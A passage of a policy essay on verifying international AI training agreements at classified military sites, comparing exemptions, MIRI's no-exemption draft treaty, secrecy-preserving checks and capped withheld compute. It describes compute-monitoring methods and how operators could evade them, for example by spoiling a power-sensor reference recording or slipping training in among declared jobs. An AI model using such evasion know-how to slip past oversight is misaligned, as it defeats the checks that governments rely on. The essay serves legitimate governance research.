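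Negotiators could restore the premise by copying the NPT's division of states into two groups. A few named countries could train military models as they pleased, everyone else would accept limits, and exclusions in the privileged countries would hide only lawful work. But the other states would have to accept an unequal bargain, and the agreement would not limit Washington or Beijing. It could not be the kind of treaty that Scher and Thiergart consider, in which the two check each other.

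Supporters of this view have a good reply that the need for secrecy remains even if the premise no longer holds. A model trained on intercepted messages would be just as secret under a cap on training. The chemical weapons case supports them. The United States had given up chemical weapons and was bound by the same ban as everyone else, yet some members of Congress feared that inspectors looking for poison gas would learn unrelated secrets.

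But the reply shows only that states need protection, and does little to settle who should decide how much. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, early 1998), the arms control analyst Amy Smithson wrote that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's inspection rules because they already protected secrets amply. The US Additional Protocol also offers protections short of refusal. According to Burk, only inspectors the United States accepts may visit, and no other state can demand a visit.

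If every state had the same discretion, the others would also learn nothing from a refusal. In the same testimony, Burk said that refusing access can itself be significant evidence of cheating, and gave North Korea's refusal as an example. That refusal was suspicious because North Korea had no right to refuse. If every member of an AI agreement could turn inspectors away without explanation, an honest government protecting its intelligence work and a dishonest one hiding a banned training run would both refuse, and both would be within their rights.

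### How critics answered the chemical weapons power, and who copied it

Some Clinton administration officials defended the president's power to refuse chemical inspections as standard language that would protect the United States from frivolous requests. Others said it was harmless because no president would use it. In *Still Rudderless* (1999), Smithson replied that the treaty already had ways to deter and punish frivolous requests. Against the claim that the power was harmless, she quoted Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, who argued that if the United States never meant to use the power, enacting it only invited other countries to do the same and made cheats harder to catch.

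Tucker, writing in 2001, considered the president's power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds the most damaging of three exemptions that Congress had given the United States. The others barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis and sharply reduced the number of American plants open to declaration and routine inspection. He worried that a country such as Iran would one day refuse an inspection on the same grounds and leave Washington in a weak position to object. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service cited critics who said that using the power could also put the United States in breach of the treaty. Tucker thought Congress unlikely to repeal all three exemptions, so he suggested that President George W. Bush pledge not to use the power to refuse inspections while in office, though the next president would have been free to use it.

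India adopted a version of the power. Section 4 of *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets the central government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection to be against India's national security or economic interests. The Indian power covers fewer places than the American one, but they are among the places that matter most to the treaty, and economic interests are a much looser ground than security. Tucker listed Russia alongside India as having begun to copy the American exemptions, without specifying which of the three Russia was copying. According to Smithson, two countries also told the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad.

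Other governments copied American conduct during inspections as well. US officials had limited the number of munitions that inspectors could tag for checking, and had refused to let them weigh bulk containers of chemical agent. Smithson reported that Russia and South Korea then repeated the American reasons almost word for word to justify restricting the tagging and sampling of their own munitions, and that India resisted the use of weighing equipment. She thought India might have learned of the American position some other way, but Indian officials sat on the council that had seen the US inspection arrangements.

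This is evidence of imitation, though it doesn't show that the power to refuse has blocked an inspection. Challenge inspections are still untested, so neither government has faced what most worried the critics. Still, the prospect of inspections at home may have discouraged the United States from using the treaty. It publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons but never asked for a challenge inspection there. Tucker suggested that it might have feared revealing its intelligence or facing a retaliatory inspection. In an AI agreement, fear of retaliation could likewise deter a government with large classified computing halls from asking to inspect another country's.

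## Second view: no AI facility should be exempt

Under this view, no government could keep a large computing site out of an AI agreement. Armies and intelligence agencies would declare their chips and show that they were following the rules, as companies would, although inspectors might check them less intrusively. The fullest version is the draft agreement that MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, published in November 2025 with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

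### Why the owner would not matter

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think developers are not on track to learn how to give such a system safe goals, and that a system without safe goals could plausibly cause human extinction. If they are right, an army that trained such a model would create the same danger as a company that did. The army might guard the model better, but guards mostly keep outsiders away, and this danger would come from the model itself.

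The draft's definitions follow the same logic. Any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorization counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. This would apply even if an army exceeded the limits to build a better translator of intercepted messages. Under the US nuclear exclusion, by contrast, an activity is exempt from inspection because of its association with national security.

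Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A country could open 99% of its computing to inspectors and still have enough left for a forbidden training run. Exemptions would also create suspicion. Scher and colleagues expect Beijing and Washington each to assume that the other is hiding chips, which could wreck the agreement even if both were honest.

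How much ownership matters depends on which danger negotiators fear. Negotiators who mostly feared criminals using a public chatbot to design a pathogen could reasonably treat a model on an isolated military network as a smaller risk. Those who feared what a rival's armed forces might do with AI would want to inspect military sites most of all. The claim that the owner makes no difference is strongest for the danger that concerns MIRI, a model that nobody can control.

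### Thresholds and the chip register

The draft sets its limits by the number of operations in a training run and the number of chips in one cluster. Scher and colleagues describe these limits as best guesses that need further study.

| Activity or cluster | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval or oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
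| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Up to 16 H100-equivalents | May stay outside declared facilities |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that Belfield described as the usual trigger for extra scrutiny. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The draft would therefore stop frontier training. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach the same ability by about two-thirds each year.

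The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster that small could reach the monitored level unnoticed, but would struggle to reach the banned one. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work together on a job. The draft's examples include "every supercomputer".

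Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find all its clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and file a register. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Under an appendix to the draft, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would take two years over clusters of 16 to 100. The two-year period conflicts with the 120-day deadline and would leave time to finish a banned run on a cluster near the top of that range.

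A defense ministry may find the rules on training data harder to accept than the rules on buildings. Before any run above 10²² operations, a state must report the training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and give its staff supervised access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. These rules would apply to a military that adapted a commercial model to secret intelligence, if the run exceeded the threshold. The commentary lists classified data among the material that inspectors must protect from disclosure, so Scher and colleagues evidently expect them to see some. The inspectorate may make exceptions for activities that its director-general deems safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, but the draft does not list secrecy as grounds for an exception.

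The register raises a similar problem. The inspectorate must pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering it, so an American declaration of a classified computing hall would go to Beijing.

### Lighter checks for military data centers

Article VII requires continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster, through methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Article VII(5) lets the inspectorate vary these methods based on how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A more sensitive site might get more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for any who enter.

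Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their data centers may exceed the 16-chip limit while doing work unrelated to AI. They would still require verification that such a site was not being used for dangerous AI work. Under Article VII(3), if the inspectorate cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. By contrast, under the Pentagon's procedure for nuclear declarations, missing information keeps inspectors out.

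Militaries would get little benefit from the lighter checks at first. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, and until better technology exists, verification would likely require people continuously on site or chips switched off. They consider another two to five years the most relevant estimate of how long secure monitoring hardware will take to develop. A military that signed before that hardware was ready would probably have to admit inspectors or do without its larger AI clusters.

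Scher and colleagues also admit that different rules for different sites could make the agreement less viable if others see them as unfair. A country that had to host foreign inspectors at its commercial data centers could fairly ask why another country's army did not have to host them. Governments would also have a reason to call more of their sites sensitive.

The draft treats members less equally on who can order an inspection. Any member may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, must approve it by consensus. Those two countries could therefore each block an inspection of their own bases, while other countries could not. Each also has a veto over the inspectorate's decisions, which might extend to an order to switch off military chips. Although MIRI's draft formally exempts no facility, it could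 give its two leading members something close to an exemption. Scher and colleagues present the council's makeup as a reflection of geopolitical realities.

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same thresholds but a council of 15 members. A majority of the council could approve a challenge inspection, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. This version follows the principle that nobody is exempt more closely, so Washington and Beijing would probably find it harder to accept. In both versions the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours, but it can help choose the inspectors and need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

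### Two agreements that already cover military sites

MIRI modeled its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can reach "any facility or location" in a member state, including military bases. Blocking an inspection under the convention takes a three-quarters vote of its council, while under MIRI's draft one objection from the United States or China would be enough.

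According to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a note from the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), this power was still unused in July 2025. The inspectorate has instead sent special missions at members' request, including to Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. It also lacked some practical arrangements for a surprise visit. As of May 31, 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told it which airports or other entry points inspectors should use.

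Members with serious suspicions have chosen responses other than a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the American-led coalition that bombed Syria in April 2018 should have requested an inspection instead. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally requested clarification, a milder step, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, and France wrote to the council again in May.

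The convention therefore shows that major powers, including the United States, Russia and China, are willing to sign a treaty that lets inspectors demand entry to a military base. It provides no evidence of what happens when inspectors make that demand. The United States and India have laws that let their governments refuse some inspections, which suggests that a government that has accepted the treaty may still refuse a request.

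The IAEA's rules for states without nuclear weapons also do not distinguish between civilian and military sites. Arab News reported that Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general at the time, told the Associated Press in 2017 that under the monitoring Iran had accepted, the agency had access to all locations "without making distinctions between military and civilian locations". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2018), a Washington think tank, traced this authority to both Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement under the NPT and the Additional Protocol. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, had argued that the protocol provided only for managed access to take environmental samples, according to Tasnim's *IAEA to Access Non-Nuclear Sites within Framework of Additional Protocol* (2015).

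Even under Amano's principle, inspectors can visit a military base only for one of the purposes for which the Additional Protocol allows access, such as ruling out undeclared nuclear work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Cindy Vestergaard, a nuclear policy researcher, said in an interview excerpted by the Stimson Center that the protocol does not open military sites unrelated to nuclear activity, but that the agency may request access if it suspects undeclared work. Comprehensive safeguards also contain one military exception, which lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine fuel, after making an arrangement with the agency.

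Armed forces would face more inspection under MIRI's draft than under either precedent. A typical army base has no nuclear material or chemical weapons, so inspectors following the precedents would visit only if they had suspicions. Many bases and intelligence agencies could have more than 16 H100-equivalents, and the draft would put each of those sites under continuous monitoring even without suspicion. The IAEA precedent is also weaker as a model because the states that accepted access to military sites had given up nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-weapon states kept their military programs out of inspections. In AI, the United States and China would be in the position of the nuclear-weapon states.

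### Would a major power sign?

The main objection to this view is that no major power would accept it. Washington currently opposes even new international oversight bodies for AI, and this agreement would put foreign monitoring inside its military data centers. Article XII could make defense officials still more reluctant, because it allows members to use cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force against AI hardware involved in a violation. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in declared facilities because other states could disable them more easily, but a general could see the register as a list of targets. A state could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but only with 12 months' notice and after giving up or disabling its large AI clusters.

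Scher and colleagues agree that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. But they argue that governments would accept much more if their leaders understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. They also suggest proceeding in stages. The two governments would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacity of the data centers. Only later would they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

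Cold War history gives this reply some support. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites, and the 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But fear did not always produce inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war, yet the test ban they signed the following year covered only explosions they could check for from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. Governments frightened by AI might likewise limit commercial training runs and leave out military computing.

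MIRI's reply also depends on whom leaders fear. It works if a president thinks an American military project to build superintelligence would be as dangerous as a Chinese one. A president who feared only the Chinese project would want inspectors in China's military data centers and an exemption for America's.

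## Third view: check classified computing by methods that protect secrets

An inspector who wants to know whether an army kept to a training limit may be able to find out without seeing the army's data, its model or what the model is for. This would give governments an option between shutting inspectors out of a classified data center and letting them look around. A commentary in Lawfare describes the principle, in which one side runs an agreed program on its own private data, and the other side sees only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data.

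Two long studies from July 2025 work out what this would take. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues), a working paper led by the American research organization RAND, describes the methods and their weaknesses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a University of Oxford report, assesses which agreements such methods could support, including agreements that cover secret military work.

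### How to check a job without reading it

Many of the designs rely on a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a record today, keep the record secret, and prove months later that the record has not changed.

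Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, describes how rival states could use hashes. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a hall of 20,000 H100-equivalents to translate intercepted messages, under an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The check would go roughly like this:

1. Recording devices, or *taps*, on the cables between the hall's servers and the outside calculate hashes of everything that passes. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The agency keeps the traffic.
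2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The agency feeds the matching records into a sealed room on its own premises. Computers there confirm that the records fit the hashes and run the same jobs again on the model the agency declared.
4. If the results match and the rules allow the jobs, the room releases only the list of hashes that passed.

The inspectors learn that the hall was doing permitted work at the times they picked, but not which language the agency was translating or whose messages it had.

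A small sample can be enough to catch a large violation. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least about 32% of this hall's chip-hours in a year. If the agency has to account for every chip-hour and inspectors check chip-hours at random, the chance that 12 checks all miss the run is 0.68¹², or about 1%. A secret fine-tuning run that took only 0.1% of the hours would need about 4,600 checks for the same confidence. Both figures assume that a false record never passes a check, and ensuring that is the hard part.

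### The RAND-led paper's six layers

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Their methods would therefore cover the translation hall but not necessarily a few hundred chips running a finished model on a base. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared jobs happened as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that declared data centers did no other large jobs, and that no large data centers are hidden. A cheat would target the task inspectors do worst, so the system is about as reliable as their work on that task.

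They then propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do all four tasks on its own.

One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. *Secure boot* lets a chip run only approved system software, which can log each job and sign a certificate describing it. *Confidential Computing*, which some chips already offer, runs an agreed program on encrypted data that neither side can view. This layer gives the fullest account of what the chips did because the chips themselves record it, but it is also hard to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure AI chips would cost $120 billion.

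A separate layer uses taps to record a sample of the data passing between servers, and computers then compare that sample with the declared jobs. The taps can fit onto existing equipment, and their makers can design them for security alone. But they work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced networking hardware to capture everything that passes between chips.

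Power sensors are a cruder form of compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much work a hall's chips did from the electricity it used, then compare that with the declared jobs. Small jobs can go undetected because they fall within the margin of error. Inspectors also can't confirm from power use that a declared job really happened, so this layer adds a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that reruns random pieces of the declared work. The inspectors supply and guard these machines so that they can trust the results. The operator controls everything that enters or leaves the cluster's room, and might enclose the room in metal to block radio signals.

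The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying by national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology and rely on big projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues admit that a violator could use a small, carefully vetted and closely watched team, and secret military projects often have such teams.

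Baker and colleagues write mostly about protecting company secrets and say little about what an army would reveal, so the right-hand column below is largely an inference from how each method works.

| Method | What inspectors are meant to learn | What a military operator would still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Whether the chips ran only permitted jobs | How many chips report, and some details of their system software |
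| Taps on network traffic | Whether the traffic fits the declared jobs | How much traffic there is and when it surges |
| Power sensors | Whether the chips did more work than declared | The size of the hall and its busiest hours |
| Re-running samples on a trusted cluster | Whether a sampled job happened as described | Nothing by design, but secret models and data enter a room of foreign-supplied machines |
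| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | The names and roles of some cleared staff |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agency can find | Nothing beyond what rivals already collect |

Operators could hide much of the timing. In Cankaya's design, the operator forwards the hashes in batches or at random moments, so their arrival times don't reveal when the hall was busy. On-site computers could also analyze the power readings and report only an alarm.

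The location and size of a server hall are harder to keep secret, because inspectors can't put a tap on a hall they don't know about. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than a model or its training data. They respond to the worry that a register would give an enemy targets by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is weaker for intelligence agencies, because satellites can find many missile bases anyway, while a server hall inside an office building may be unknown to rivals until someone declares it.

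The personnel measures pose a different problem. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly in person to protect whistleblowers. A counterintelligence officer would see those meetings as a chance for a foreign service to recruit cleared staff.

### What the Oxford report expects to be possible

Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem hard. They assume that developers can split training among many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that future treaties might regulate even those uses in detail. A plan that works only if the military is exempt would therefore not meet their requirements.

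They then judge whether states could verify several kinds of agreement, both in 2025 and after five years of serious effort. States could not verify rules on data center computing in 2025, but could after the five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, verifiability would rise only from "very limited" to "limited", because weapons move around and governments are especially secretive about them. A drone also has no fixed cable that inspectors could tap.

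The change for data centers depends largely on a *neutral mutually verified data center*. The parties to the agreement would build, maintain and guard it together, and none of them could read the data inside. Each country's own data centers would produce hashes of the code, models and data they used. When a check was due, the country would encrypt the material and send it to the neutral center. Computers there would confirm that it matched the earlier hashes, run the other side's tests on it and release only the results. The tests could stay secret too, so a developer could not train a model just to pass them.

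Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce hashes that a rival would believe: using the Confidential Computing features already in some leading chips, or adding new devices to the network. The devices could be ready much sooner than new features inside chips, perhaps after only several months of focused work, but installing them at scale raises cost and engineering questions that the paper leaves open. Both approaches require the two sides to inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

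The neutral center has a drawback for a military, because a copy of a secret model would leave the classified network for a building that a rival helped construct. Cankaya's design avoids this by putting the sealed room inside the operator's own facility and letting no confidential data leave, even encrypted. But then the inspectors' foreign machines have to be inside the classified site. Supporters of this view therefore have to persuade a defense ministry to accept one of these two arrangements.

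To make the choice easier, Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centers built into shipping containers. Inspectors could check one and attach monitoring equipment, and the military could then move it to an undisclosed location. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, which would reduce what inspectors could see by accident.

### What researchers had built by late 2026

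*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports one of the more encouraging experiments. Kimpson clamped a current sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model learned the patterns of the declared work (answering prompts and sitting idle) and treated anything else as suspicious. In a test where the operator hid training between stretches of declared work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

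This method would suit a classified site because the sensor reads no data and inspectors need no examples of the tricks a cheat might use. Earlier systems learned to recognize training from labeled examples and did worse against some tricks missing from those examples. According to Kimpson, detection in an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp fell to between 48% and 88% for one disguised form of fine-tuning, until they added a second test.

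The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. Inspectors make it on the operator's own chips, and an operator who trains a model during the recording can spoil it. Kimpson found that about a minute and a half of training, mixed into some 28 minutes of the recording that sets the alarm threshold, made the monitor miss training that shared the chip with declared work. The monitor raised no false alarms that would have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need to know what a chip was doing while they recorded it, and the operator of a secret site would be reluctant to tell them. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who changed tactics to evade the monitor.

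Work on taps is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit where a data center connects to the outside world and hash everything that passes, with no processor that both sides have to trust. The paper estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), taps work only if they catch all or almost all communication. Cankaya's design also includes sensors to detect suspicious radio and sound signals from the servers.

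Few companies and institutes do this work. In August 2026, Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full time and that spending had totalled under £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops the technology and would gain from more funding. Amodo hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment and was building a pilot system to check how operators run finished models.

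No published trial has tested one of these systems against a state trying to defeat it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot of private safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but those partners wanted the tests to succeed. Milton proposed that the institute try to disguise training so that Amodo's pilot system would not detect it, and said that a paper on the trial would be the first public one with any government collaborator. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A joint trial by the two countries would be a much harder test than any so far.

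*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the options, cites a judgment by Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding in-person audits are not yet feasible either. These audits combine surprise visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

### Would an intelligence agency allow it?

Security officials have good reason to refuse foreign-vetted equipment near secret systems. Baker and colleagues accept that a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs, watch the devices being made and take a random sample of them apart.

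Cankaya doubts that this would be enough for anything complicated. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only its chemical makeup, with no extra circuits for an inspector to find. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side brings computers it trusts, and nothing leaves the sealed room unless the computers' answers agree. Both sides have to trust only much simpler parts, such as a piece of fused glass that splits a light signal between two cables and that either side can examine under a microscope. The operator sees everything the inspectors' machines send out and can retransmit it to strip out hidden signals.

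This is a serious answer to the spying objection, but the inspectors' machines would still read secret material inside a classified building. Cankaya notes that a leak of even a few bits from the sealed room could matter. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* also reports that workshop participants found a possible clash between taps and the encryption rules of Security Level 5, a standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and discussed workarounds. An agency might still accept some of this risk, because the same equipment would let it regularly check its rivals' classified halls.

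A more immediate objection is that the strongest methods do not exist yet. Harack and colleagues say that states cannot verify rules on data center computing today, and Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. MIRI's lighter checks for sensitive sites depend on much the same missing technology. Supporters reply that governments have hardly tried, and Milton's figures support this. But the Oxford estimate assumes five years of serious effort, which had barely begun by August 2026, with 15 engineers at work. Personnel measures could start sooner, but they are least reliable for small, secretive teams.

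A separate gap is that methods that protect secrets can't check data centers their owners haven't declared. In a forum discussion headed *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that Cankaya's scheme fails if a government can build data centers the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed, and said the solutions were more political than technical. Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory and rely on intelligence agencies to find the rest.

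The privacy protections are also strongest when a check passes. If a record fails to match its hash, the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that altered a bit in memory. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate, with the operator disclosing more at each step. Baker and colleagues list similar steps, including more intrusive checks and temporary shutdowns. An honest army with a faulty server could therefore have to reveal secrets or look guilty.

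Any agreement would have to settle how much doubt to tolerate, because better equipment can reduce doubt but not eliminate it. War on the Rocks draws this lesson from the test ban talks, which ended with underground tests left out of the ban. The numbers of inspections that Washington and Moscow proposed reflected political judgments about acceptable uncertainty, and the two governments never agreed on a number.

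## Fourth view: allow withheld military compute, but limit it

Under this view, an AI agreement would let every military keep some computing that inspectors never see, and would specify how much, where and on what terms. Its supporters expect governments to withhold something whatever the agreement requires. The United States and India both joined a chemical weapons treaty that gives no right to refuse an inspection, then passed laws that let them refuse some. If governments behave that way, an agreement with no exemptions may leave each state to choose its own, and rivals will not know how large those exemptions are.

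A limit is useful even if nobody looks inside the withheld halls, because other states can work out the worst case. If a state may keep 5,000 H100-equivalents secret, its rivals can calculate how large a model those chips could train in a year and decide whether to accept that risk. A limit would also make it a violation to close a hall beyond the allowance, whereas a refusal is no evidence of cheating if every state may turn inspectors away whenever it likes.

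Researchers have developed this position less fully than the others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed AI agreements into 34 categories, from chip registries to whistleblower protection, and none is an allowance for military compute. Most of the detail has to come from older treaties whose negotiators had a similar problem.

### Three treaties that limit secrecy

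#### Closed areas under the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions. If sensors detected a suspicious tremor, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, which might contain a missile base or a weapons laboratory. The inspected state could declare *restricted-access sites* of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organization preparing to run the inspections. The treaty doesn't limit the number of sites, so a state could declare hundreds of small ones.

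Other terms stop these sites from blocking the whole search. They must be at least 20 meters apart, so a state can't merge them into one closed zone. Inspectors may place instruments up to the boundary and look at any open ground inside. No point in a 4-square-kilometer site, whatever its shape, is more than about 1.1 kilometers from the edge. The state has to show inspectors a site's boundaries only when they ask to enter a place that includes it, so the state never needs to publish a list of secret locations.

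Inspectors can still get in if they convince the state that they need to enter and cannot do the work from outside. A few of them may then enter for specific tasks, and the state may cover unrelated equipment. The state makes the final decision on access, but if it refuses, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. No dispute has tested these terms, because the treaty is not in force. Several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

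Limiting the area a state can withhold from inspection would not work well for AI. An underground nuclear test can cause aftershocks and leak radioactive gas beyond the fence, but a training run leaves behind a file, which inspectors could not detect from outside. A building with 100,000 H100s takes up far less than one square kilometer, so an AI agreement would have to limit the chips or their power supply instead.

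#### Nuclear material for submarines

The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to build nuclear explosives, but it doesn't forbid them to use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as submarine reactors. As the Vienna research center VCDNP (2023) explains, the committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement therefore needed a rule for material that a state may lawfully take out of safeguards. The result was paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. It sets out a procedure:

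1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It promises not to use the material in nuclear weapons while safeguards are off, and confirms that it is not breaking an earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use.
2. The two sides agree an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material.
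4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but only to matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, points out that safeguards lapse only while the material is being used for the military activity. Other states can therefore learn how much material is outside safeguards without learning what the navy does with it. The IAEA receives no such total under the US exclusion.

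No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. In 2026 Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating an arrangement under the paragraph. It will go to the agency's Board of Governors once Australia and the agency's staff agree on it, according to *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a speech by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, for all three partners.

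China wants other governments involved sooner. It called for intergovernmental talks on the subject in a 2025 document published by the IAEA, and reported there that representatives of 33 member states had attended a workshop China held that April. The AUKUS partners reply that the IAEA's statute lets the agency negotiate such matters confidentially with each member, and they call China's campaign political interference. Some independent experts are also uneasy about the paragraph. Rauf (2023), a former IAEA official, calls it a "loop hole" and thinks the board missed a chance in November 2021 to consult on whether to close it.

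Brazil, which is building its own nuclear submarine, opened talks with the IAEA in 2022 on the equivalent clause in its safeguards agreement. Brazil is harder to monitor than Australia because it plans to make its own fuel, while Australia is to receive complete, sealed reactors. South Korea also has plans for nuclear submarines, and the IAEA's head welcomed its commitment to nonproliferation in November 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). At least three countries are now interested in an exemption that nobody used for half a century. An allowance for military AI would probably attract users much faster, since most armed forces already have a use for computing.

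#### Inspection quotas for tanks and aircraft

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep on the continent. The limits included 20,000 tanks for each bloc, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* set the number of visits each country had to accept as a percentage of its "objects of verification", mostly regiments, airfields and storage sites. The quota was 20% in the first 120 days, 10% a year during three years of weapons cuts, 20% in the next 120 days, and 15% a year after that.

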